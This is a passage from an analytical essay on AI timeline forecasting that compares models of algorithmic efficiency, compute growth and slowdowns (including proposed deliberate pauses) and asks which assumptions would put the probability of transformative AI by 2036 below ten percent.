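where the growth rate is logarithmic. If the exponent and the gap barely changed in early 2026, the growth rate rose sevenfold. Had effective compute been growing 12x a year until then, it would since have grown 12^7, or about 36 million-fold, a year. If it had been growing only 1.5x a year, the new rate would be 1.5^7, or about 17x. The second reading is far more plausible. It implies that OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled and has since returned to roughly the pace that forecasters were already assuming.

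The individual models fit this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect within months. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent slope. Since late 2022, loss has fallen by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

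Loss alone also cannot separate efficiency from compute, because better methods and more training compute both lower it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. According to gw, both contributed to the fall in loss in 2026.

Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before 2026, so it could distort the earlier slope but not create the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

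Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and published Anthropic's losses in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR sees a less clear acceleration at Anthropic, and no break at the corresponding time in two general indices of capability.

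### The rates in the forecasting models

The models differ in how fast they assume algorithmic efficiency is growing and in whether that rate can change. Some extend a past rate, while others use past growth only as a starting point and calculate later growth from research inputs.

| Model | Efficiency growth per year | How the model continues it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Past trend in computer vision, adjusted | Extrapolates it, up to a limit |
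| Full Takeoff Model | 1.3x | Generates it from research inputs |
| "Crunch time" update | 3x | Extrapolates it, with a slowdown in two of three scenarios |
| GATE | 2x at first | Generates it from research spending, up to a limit |
| AI Futures Model | Inferred from the time-horizon trend | Generates it from coding, experiments and research taste |
| Kwa's model | 5x in January 2026 | Generates it from labour and computing power |
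| Simple task-horizon forecasts | None | Extend the horizon trend, which already contains any gains |

Davidson's 1.3x is below every estimate in the previous table, and Kwa's 5x is above all of them except the upper end of the interval from Ho and colleagues. Kwa's figure is an educated guess about 2026, when developers also gain from reinforcement learning and from AI's help with research, so the older measurements do not rule it out. The rate also changes over time in his model, and in most of his simulations efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035, an average of roughly 2x to 6x a year.

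In the models that generate progress, an error in the past rate counts twice, because it changes both the starting speed and the estimated return on research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual calculation:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest version of the research equation, r equals 1/β, so the Full Takeoff Model's β of 0.8 gives an r of 1.25. If efficiency had really grown a fifth more slowly on a logarithmic scale, r and β would both be 1. Progress would then start from a lower rate and respond less to automated research.

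### Ten years at three rates

The next table assumes that training compute grows 4x a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, or about a million-fold in total, and combines this with three rates of efficiency growth. It starts from effective compute of 10^29 FLOP, roughly the level reached by growing the "crunch time" update's 2024 starting point at 12x a year for two years. The last two columns show when effective compute reaches that update's requirement and when it reaches Davidson's original median.

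| Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency gained by end of 2036 | Effective compute gained | Reaches 2 × 10^32 FLOP | Reaches 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 58x | 60 million | Early 2031 | End of 2035 |
| 3x | 59,000x | 62 billion | January 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| 5x | 9.8 million | 10 trillion | Mid-2029 | May 2032 |

The fastest rate yields about 170,000 times as much effective compute as the slowest, a difference of just over five orders of magnitude. The gap between the two requirements is smaller, at less than four orders of magnitude. But Cotra's comparisons with biology span more than three times as many orders of magnitude as the difference in effective compute. For a forecaster who takes that whole range seriously, the requirement matters more than the efficiency rate.

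The rate of algorithmic progress can still change the probability considerably. For example, an invented distribution for the compute requirement might have a median of 10^36 FLOP and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude before excluding the requirements that developers have already passed. After that exclusion, the probability of meeting the requirement by the end of 2036 is 56% if algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5x a year, 82% at 3x and 93% at 5x. With compute growing this fast, the probability stays far above 10% even if algorithms improve very slowly.

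The table's starting point also depends on an estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency has grown 1.5x a year since 2022 instead of 3x, effective compute at the end of 2026 is about one-sixteenth of the value in the table. If efficiency then keeps growing at 1.5x a year, effective compute would reach 10^36 FLOP in mid-2037, just after the deadline.

### If efficiency gains depend on scale

All these calculations multiply efficiency by compute as if the two were independent, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that efficiency partly depends on compute. If a new method helps more in larger training runs, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from spending more on compute.

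The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% figure is projecting gains from scaling up an existing invention.

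If compute keeps growing at its past pace, the forecast hardly depends on how a model divides past growth between compute and algorithmic efficiency, because the combined growth is the same. But if compute growth slows, a model that treats the two as separate inputs lowers only the growth rate of compute. Algorithmic efficiency growth should fall too, so the model overestimates combined growth.

How much the forecasts should fall depends on the share of efficiency growth that comes from scale. The 88% figure is too high for this purpose because the Transformer already gave an efficiency gain of about 77x at 2017 compute levels, which later growth in compute raised to 352x. Growth in compute after 2017 accounts for about 35% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, counting this increase and the whole gain from the Chinchilla rule.

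Suppose compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x a year until the end of 2026, when compute growth drops to 1.5x a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute then grows at 29% of its former pace, and the part of efficiency growth that depends on scale slows by the same proportion.

| Share of efficiency growth that depends on scale | Efficiency growth after the slowdown | Effective compute gained in ten years | Level at end of 2036 (FLOP) |
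|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x a year | 3.4 million | 3 × 10^35 |
| 35% | 2.3x a year | 220,000 | 2 × 10^34 |
| 88% | 1.5x a year | 3,600 | 4 × 10^32 |

Accepting the objection can therefore lower a forecast that assumes a severe slowdown by up to three orders of magnitude. It would not change whether either of the two requirements used above is met by the end of 2036, because effective compute passes 2 × 10^32 FLOP and falls short of 10^36 FLOP in every row. It would change the result for a requirement between about 4 × 10^32 and 3 × 10^35 FLOP.

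Davidson thinks the bias in AI companies' own estimates is small, because they probably compare each new generation of methods with the one just before it. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the 2026 methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. With only 2025's compute, they would be 2.5 times as efficient. About a quarter of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, would come from the larger training run.

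Even a quarter could affect whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation. It would lower an r of 1.25 to about 0.95, and in the models Davidson describes, progress with a fixed supply of chips keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at equal compute, which would replace the invented numbers with measured ones.

A compute slowdown could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Kwa's model captures part of the link between compute and efficiency, because compute is one of its inputs to research. The Direct Approach has no such link, so lowering its compute growth without also lowering its efficiency growth gives a date that is too early.

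## What a slowdown in compute growth after 2030 would do

The training compute of frontier models has grown about 4x a year since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, and about 5x a year for frontier language models. That pace is unlikely to last until 2036. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy among the limits that could soon slow it. How much a slowdown lowers the 2036 probability depends on how far away the milestone is when the slowdown begins.

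### Why compute growth is likely to slow

Some of the past growth in training compute came from sources that will run out, such as longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier training compute has grown 4.8x a year, but compute for a run of fixed length has grown only 3.2x a year. If developers stop extending runs once they last a year, growth falls to the lower rate around March 2029 (90% confidence interval February 2028 to November 2030).

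The leading company's share of the world's AI chips is another such source. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, projected that world AI compute would grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027 and the leading company's share 1.5x a year, so that the company's own compute would grow about 3.4x a year. If its share kept growing at that 1.5x rate, a company that started with a fifth of the world's chips would own all of them after four years, and its compute could then grow only as fast as the world's.

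Money is a looser limit on compute growth. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the present world economy, around the end of 2031. Unless AI has transformed the economy by then, revenue growth must slow, and growth in chip spending will probably slow too.

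Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Growth from 2025 to 2035 would then average only about 1.5x a year.

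Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a 2025 estimate by the AI Futures Project that AI computing worldwide would use 435 gigawatts by 2030, nearly as much electricity as the United States now uses on average. Three more doublings would bring it to roughly the world's current electricity use. More efficient chips allow compute to grow faster than power use, but efficiency gains would have to provide a growing share of the growth in compute.

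The date when training data would limit compute growth is much less certain. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If training compute grew 5x a year from GPT-4's roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, it would reach the low end of that range in late 2027 and the high end around the end of 2032. AI-generated data could raise the limit further.

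None of these limits is fixed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that if AI becomes as capable as it predicts, companies will have strong incentives and more resources to overcome the bottlenecks. Investment is therefore most likely to fall sharply if AI has disappointed by 2030, and that is also the case in which a slowdown would delay the milestone most.

### A model in which time horizons follow compute

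The most direct attempt to work out what a slowdown would do to the time-horizon trend comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. They also assume that algorithms improve according to a research equation like GATE's, with experiment compute, E, as the only input:

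rate of improvement in A ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, then,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

At recent growth rates, half of any gap from this long-run path closes within months, so the model ignores the adjustment period.

If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, the horizon follows

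growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, and all growth rates are logarithmic. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates. If the equation is right, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute growth slows from 4x to 2x a year, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

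Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, guessing which chips the company used and what it paid for them. Compute and the task horizon both grow nearly exponentially. They could do so even if compute contributed only a little to the horizon's growth, so testing the model requires varying compute while holding the algorithms fixed.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

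Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are families of language models that come in several sizes, and each developer used much the same methods for every size in its family. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

Whitfill and colleagues mostly inferred the models' horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark. The fit levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Llama's developers used the same amount of training text for every size. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla law raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

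The fitted slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. If training compute grows 4x a year, algorithmic progress must account for the remaining 3.4x. The paper's own calculation, from the models in METR's data, gives 3.5x a year.

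Unlike most estimates in the previous section, this one includes post-training. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x, and the slope comes from only two model families, neither recent. The test supports a steady relationship between training compute and horizon over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it cannot show that the relationship will hold for projects that take humans years.

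### Delays of four and seven years

The paper projects future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and extends the final year's growth rate beyond that. It assumes that operations per dollar keep improving as they did from 2018 to 2025. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

On this path, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the simple trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth must happen after compute growth has slowed.

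Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case in which extra compute helps less as models grow, as the levelling-off in their data might suggest. In that case, the delay before AI can complete week-long tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two. The evidence for this pattern is weak, but if it is right, the main results understate the delay.

Recent progress has made the first of these dates outdated. From the illustrative starting point used earlier, a horizon of about 40 hours in late November 2026, the horizon has to double only twice more to reach a month of work. Even at seven months per doubling, that would happen by early 2028, before the projected slowdown has much effect. The relationship between compute growth and horizon growth may still hold for longer tasks.

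### The missing software feedback loop

The model rules out a software-only feedback loop by assuming that more AI research does not speed up algorithmic progress unless experiment compute also grows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and limit their forecast to the period before any such loop takes over. Their results are therefore not evidence that a compute slowdown would prevent a software-only loop.

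An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. With estimates for OpenAI that give labour two-thirds of the weight in research, and staff growth of 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this result assumes that labour grows only through hiring.

By the same equation, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year instead of 1.6x to keep the horizon on its old trend. Over six years, that is about 5,000 times as much labour as ordinary hiring would supply. For AI to make up the difference, it would have to automate more than 99.9% of research tasks, under the 1/(1 − f) rule and starting from no automation. Less automation could still offset part of the slowdown for some years.

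Progress since 2025 also puts strict proportionality in doubt. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, which under strict proportionality would require compute growth to have risen from 4x to about 11x a year. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that research compute did contribute, which would make the evidence more consistent with the model.

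Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that horizons had grown faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning. That rapid increase cannot continue once reinforcement learning makes up most of their training compute, so he expected horizon growth to start returning to its long-run average at about that time. But horizons kept growing quickly in early 2026. He may have been right about the cause but too early about the date, in which case doubling times could lengthen before 2030 even if total compute stays on trend.

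### A slowdown at the end of 2030

Suppose that the horizon is 40 hours in late November 2026 and that the doubling time doubles at the end of 2030. The slowdown then starts after 49 months, with 72 months left until the end of 2036. If the horizon initially doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 13.6 times before the slowdown and reaches about 250 work-years. If it initially doubles every seven months, it doubles only seven times in that period and reaches about 2.6 work-years.

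| Doubling time until the end of 2030 | Horizon at the end of 2030 | At the end of 2036, no slowdown | At the end of 2036, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 250 work-years | 260 million work-years | 260,000 work-years |
| 7 months | 2.6 work-years | 3,200 work-years | 90 work-years |
| 14 months | 0.23 work-years | 8 work-years | 1.3 work-years |

The largest figures have no practical meaning, except that any plausible target would already have been met.

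For a target of 100 work-years, the slowdown makes no difference in the first row, because the horizon reaches the target in July 2030. In the second row, it moves the date from January 2034 to about the end of February 2037, two months after the deadline. In the third, it moves the date from 2041 to 2051, but the target would miss the deadline even without the slowdown. A target of one work-year is still met in every row, although only at the end of 2035 in the third.

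The next table converts these dates into probabilities using the earlier illustrative forecast, in which the doubling time has a median of seven months and an 80% range of 3.5 to 14 months. It also includes an extreme case in which the horizon stops growing at the end of 2030.

| Target | No slowdown | Growth halves | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 98% | 92% | 66% |
| 100 work-years | 74% | 49% | 15% |
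| 10,000 work-years | 44% | 21% | 3% |
| Equal weight on all three | 72% | 54% | 28% |

If the three targets are equally plausible, a slowdown that is certain to happen and halves the growth rate therefore lowers the 2036 probability by 18 percentage points. Giving the trend only a 70% chance of lasting, as before, would lower the result from 54% to 38%. Most of the lost probability comes from simulations with doubling times of roughly five to ten months, which would otherwise reach the larger targets between 2031 and 2036. A slowdown after 2030 matters mainly when progress before 2030 is slow, because four years of growth at the recent pace would leave little for the slowdown to delay.

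### The same slowdown in the other models

In models with a training requirement, slower compute growth directly slows the growth of effective compute. It also slows algorithmic progress if new methods depend on scale or large experiments. The next table starts from the previous section's 10^29 FLOP of effective compute at the end of 2026 and halves the logarithmic growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency at the end of 2030.

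| Growth until the end of 2030 | Growth afterwards | Effective compute at the end of 2036 | Reaches 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x a year | 12x a year | 6 × 10^39 FLOP | Mid-2033 |
| 12x a year | 3.5x a year | 4 × 10^36 FLOP | End of 2035 |
| 6x a year | 6x a year | 6 × 10^36 FLOP | End of 2035 |
| 6x a year | 2.4x a year | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | End of 2040 |

With fast early growth, the slowdown delays reaching Davidson's median requirement by two and a half years, but compute still reaches it by 2036. With slow early growth, the delay is five years, and compute no longer reaches the requirement by 2036. Compute reaches the lower requirement from the "crunch time" update, 2 × 10^32 FLOP, by mid-2031 in all four rows.

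The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model for METR already include a slowdown in compute growth, so a forecaster who adjusts their results for one would count it twice. In Kwa's model, growth in a company's compute drops from 2.6x to 2x a year around 2030 and then keeps falling. Compute rises about 90-fold from the start of 2030 to the end of 2036, compared with 800-fold if it had kept growing 2.6x a year. Kwa chose the path after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's.

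Compute is also an input to research in Kwa's equations. With parameter values in the middle of his ranges, a fall in compute growth from 2.6x to 2x a year would eventually lower the annual growth factor of software efficiency by about a quarter, for instance from 4x to 3x, if labour kept growing at the same rate. Growth in human labour slows even more sharply, but automation offsets enough of this that the median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

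The compute available to each human or AI coder also depends on how fast automation proceeds. Each coder has much less than today in the simulations that finish around 2030, but about as much as today in those that finish around 2035. A shortage of experiment compute is therefore a greater problem for the earliest dates than for dates near 2036.

In the AI Futures Project's model, extra AI labour makes up for less of a shortage of experiment compute than it does in Kwa's. But in most of its simulations, software contributes more than training compute to progress towards AGI. In those simulations, a compute slowdown matters more for its effect on experiments than for its effect on training. When the group lowered its projections for compute and staff in December 2025, its date for a superhuman coder moved by only about a year. In GATE, the planner can respond to high returns from AI by building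 more chips, so investment falls short only if those returns are too low to justify the cost.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Governments and companies could also slow AI development on purpose. Most of the forecasts assume they will not, so a deliberate slowdown has to be accounted for separately.

In a small example of a slowdown, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

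The effect on the forecasts is tiny because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if companies applied the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

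*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Its estimate for superintelligence is close to Lifland's for white-collar work, but it is not an independent check because it uses the AI Futures Project's own model.

Limits on research compute have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, and move the rest to customers and safety research. It roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In its example, a company now uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of about four. If the company's total compute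 then grew 2.6x a year, its research compute would return to the old level in about eighteen months. A fixed percentage cap therefore causes a one-time delay and does not permanently lower the growth rate of research compute.

A one-year delay changes the 2036 probability very little when most of the distribution falls well before that year. It would lower Lifland's August figure for an Automated Coder, about 70%, by roughly two percentage points.

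Competition makes it hard for one company or country to prolong the delay much on its own. In the passage on the delay, Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at rarely more than a few months, and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown might also hold China back somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models and algorithms to copy. But a delay of many years would probably require an international agreement.

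The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan to postpone superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments adopted and enforced such a plan in time, superintelligence could arrive by 2036 only if the plan failed. The effect on earlier milestones would depend on the level of capability at which the limit was set. An agreement that prohibited only superintelligence could still allow an Automated Coder, or even transformative AI.

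Such an agreement is far from certain. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that the technical and governance tools for this do not yet exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

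When a slowdown starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Interpolating between the dates in Lifland's August forecast gives a chance of more than a third that an Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028, so even a perfectly enforced limit that began then could not bring the probability of reaching that milestone by 2036 below a third.

A limit that ended early might also delay the milestone by less time than the limit lasted. If the limit restricted research but not chip production, companies would have far more computing power when it ended. Kokotajlo has raised the possibility, without committing to it, that progress from the first sufficiently capable systems would then be extremely fast. If so, a limit that ended in 2034 could still leave time to reach the later milestones by the end of 2036.

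## Which settings bring the 2036 probability below ten percent

Few of these models have a published probability for the end of 2036, so most of the figures below are interpolations between the dates the forecasters published. The figure for Cotra's 2020 report uses an early review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI. Two rows use results from Hadshar, who ran the Direct Approach with numbers from more sceptical forecasters.

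| Model | Milestone | Date of forecast | Probability by the end of 2036 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's comparisons with biology | Transformative AI | 2020 | Just under 20% | Interpolated |
| Direct Approach, default inputs | Transformative AI | 2023 | 40–50% | Published median |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | Transformative AI | 2023 | About 19% | Interpolated |
| Direct Approach, experts' inputs | Transformative AI | 2023 | About 25% | Interpolated |
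| Direct Approach, latest defaults | Transformative AI | 2024 | 57–85% | Published figures for 2030 and 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | AGI | 2023 | 33%, or 30% after removing dates that have passed | Interpolated |
| GATE | AGI | 2025 | None (a single run gives 2034) | Published date |
| AI Futures Model, with Lifland's adjustments | Automated Coder | December 2025 | 53–62% | Interpolated |
| Kwa's model | 99% automation of AI research | February 2026 | Above 50% | Published median |
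| AI Futures Project's three forecasters | Automated Coder | August 2026 | 70% to above 90% | Interpolated |
| AI Futures Project | Automation of all white-collar work | November 2026 | At least 35–65% | Published figure for the end of 2027 |
| Task-horizon trend | Projects of 100 work-years, 50% reliability | Illustration, late 2026 | 74%, or 49% if growth halves after 2030 | Calculated |

All the probabilities are above ten percent, although the forecasts from August and November 2026 assume no deliberate slowdown.

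### A late date is not a low probability

Some runs of these models give dates well after 2036. One user of the AI Futures Project's website got 2042 for the Automated Coder, and according to METR's note on Kwa's model, changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the date to 2049. Each such run uses a single value for every input and so gives a single date. Estimating a probability requires varying the inputs, and some other plausible values give much earlier dates.

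Davidson's median for AGI is 2043, yet a third of his runs reach it by the end of 2036. In his distribution, the wait from 2022 to the median is three times as long as the wait to the 10% date. A forecast made at the end of 2026 with the same proportions would give less than ten percent for 2036 only if its median were later than 2056. Lifland's August forecast is wider, with a ratio of about four, which would move that threshold to the late 2060s.

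A forecast with a median of 2042 can give transformative AI a probability below ten percent by 2036, but only if its distribution is narrow. If the waiting time is lognormal, the middle 80% of the probability would have to fall between the end of 2036 and about 2050, which is a narrower range than that of any forecaster in the table.

### Sceptical inputs from a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Two of the questions concerned the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for the Direct Approach. No question covered the training requirement, so that input stayed at Epoch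 AI's default.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | 1.62x–4.5x | 1.23x–1.58x | 1.41x–1.70x |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
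| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070 stated directly | Not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, and the tournament's are 90% intervals. The experts' inputs come from only 14 to 19 people, about a third of whom specialised in fields other than AI or existential risk.

Hadshar gives no probability for 2036. If probability accumulates evenly from the start of 2023 to the end of 2050, the superforecasters' inputs give 19% and the experts' inputs 25%. Removing the runs that would already have finished lowers these figures to about 14% and 19%. These estimates are rough because the real curve is unlikely to be straight, but the superforecasters' 19% would drop below 10% only if nearly three-quarters of the probability up to 2050 came after 2036.

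These are the best-documented sceptical inputs, and they have not held up. Spending growth accounts for the largest part of the difference from Epoch AI's defaults, and algorithmic progress accounts for nearly as much. The superforecasters expected the largest experiment of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost more than that before the tournament closed. One team argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. Another suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies might soon act more sensibly. Both groups' ranges for spending growth end below Epoch AI's later estimate, and their ranges for algorithmic progress end below the 2x to 3x a year that fits the evidence.

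The Direct Approach can still give a probability below ten percent if slow growth is combined with a strict judge. Making the judge stricter by reducing the slowdown factor from 53 to 3 multiplies the compute requirement in the corrected example by about 100,000, even after Epoch AI's five-sevenths adjustment. With the superforecasters' inputs, effective compute grows roughly 2x a year once cheaper hardware is included, so the higher requirement adds about 17 years, and the 2036 probability would be a few percent at most. At 12x a year, the strict judge adds less than five years. A probability below ten percent therefore requires both assumptions, and growth has already been faster than the slow-growth assumption.

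The forecasters themselves did not accept the model's conclusions. Part of the gap between 53% and 3.75% comes from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required AI to make world output in some year exceed the previous record by more than 15%. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 13% probability of AGI by 2070 and experts gave 25%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Spread evenly over the period, these probabilities imply about 4% and 7% by the end of 2036.

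Both figures are below ten percent, but they come from direct judgement, not from any of the models. The experts' answers were also inconsistent, because they gave growth above 15% a 16% chance by 2070 but only a 10% chance by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

### A much higher training requirement

In models with a training requirement, raising it is the simplest way to get a low probability. The next table uses the invented distribution from the discussion of algorithmic efficiency, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. It again starts from effective compute of 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2026 and excludes requirements below that level. The last column gives the median requirement at which the 2036 probability is ten percent.

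| Growth in effective compute | Level at the end of 2036 (FLOP) | Median requirement needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 12x a year throughout | 6 × 10^39 | 8 × 10^44 |
| 12x a year until the end of 2030, then 3.5x | 4 × 10^36 | 5 × 10^41 |
| 6x a year until the end of 2030, then 2.4x | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^39 |
| 1.8x a year throughout | 4 × 10^31 | 10^36 |

Only the last row works with Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP, and it requires growth to fall immediately from about 12x a year to 1.8x. But the known limits on the length of training runs, chip supply and electricity mostly take effect around 2029 or later.

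In the other rows, the requirement must be thousands to hundreds of millions of times higher than Davidson's. The comparisons in Cotra's report range from 10^24 FLOP, for the learning in one human lifetime, to 10^52 FLOP, for all the computation evolution needed to produce the human brain. A forecaster who relied mainly on the evolutionary comparison could reach the medians in the table.

Current AI capabilities make this setting hard to defend. Davidson considered it plausible that automating all tasks takes up to eight orders of magnitude more compute than automating 20% of them. If all tasks require 5 × 10^41 FLOP, AI could not do 20% until effective compute reached 5 × 10^33 FLOP, about 50,000 times the present level. But Cotra's estimate of the uplift at Anthropic corresponds to AI doing about 90% of the company's research work. Her estimate is very uncertain, and AI research is probably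 easier to automate than most other work. Even so, for the setting to be right, her estimate would have to be far too high, or the gap much wider than Davidson thought plausible.

GATE users can also slow progress by capping future gains in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of 50. If efficiency would otherwise grow 3x a year, the cap removes about three orders of magnitude from ten years of growth. Effective compute would still reach almost 10^37 FLOP if compute kept growing 4x a year, so bringing the 2036 probability below ten percent also takes a high compute requirement or slower compute growth.

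### Weak feedback and slow automation

Removing the speed-up from automated research in Davidson's model lowers the 2036 probability from 33% to about 21%, so this change alone does not bring it below ten percent.

In Kwa's model, the median falls after 2036 only if returns diminish strongly (a β of roughly 0.9 or more) and automation is slow (going from 50% to 73% automation takes at least 37 times as much effective compute). Kwa draws the two inputs independently from triangular distributions. If these peak in the middle of their ranges, about 4% of draws have a β above 0.9 and about 10% have automation that slow, so both occur in roughly one simulation in 250. David Rein's more cautious range for the speed of automation, also given in METR's note, would raise that to about one in 150.

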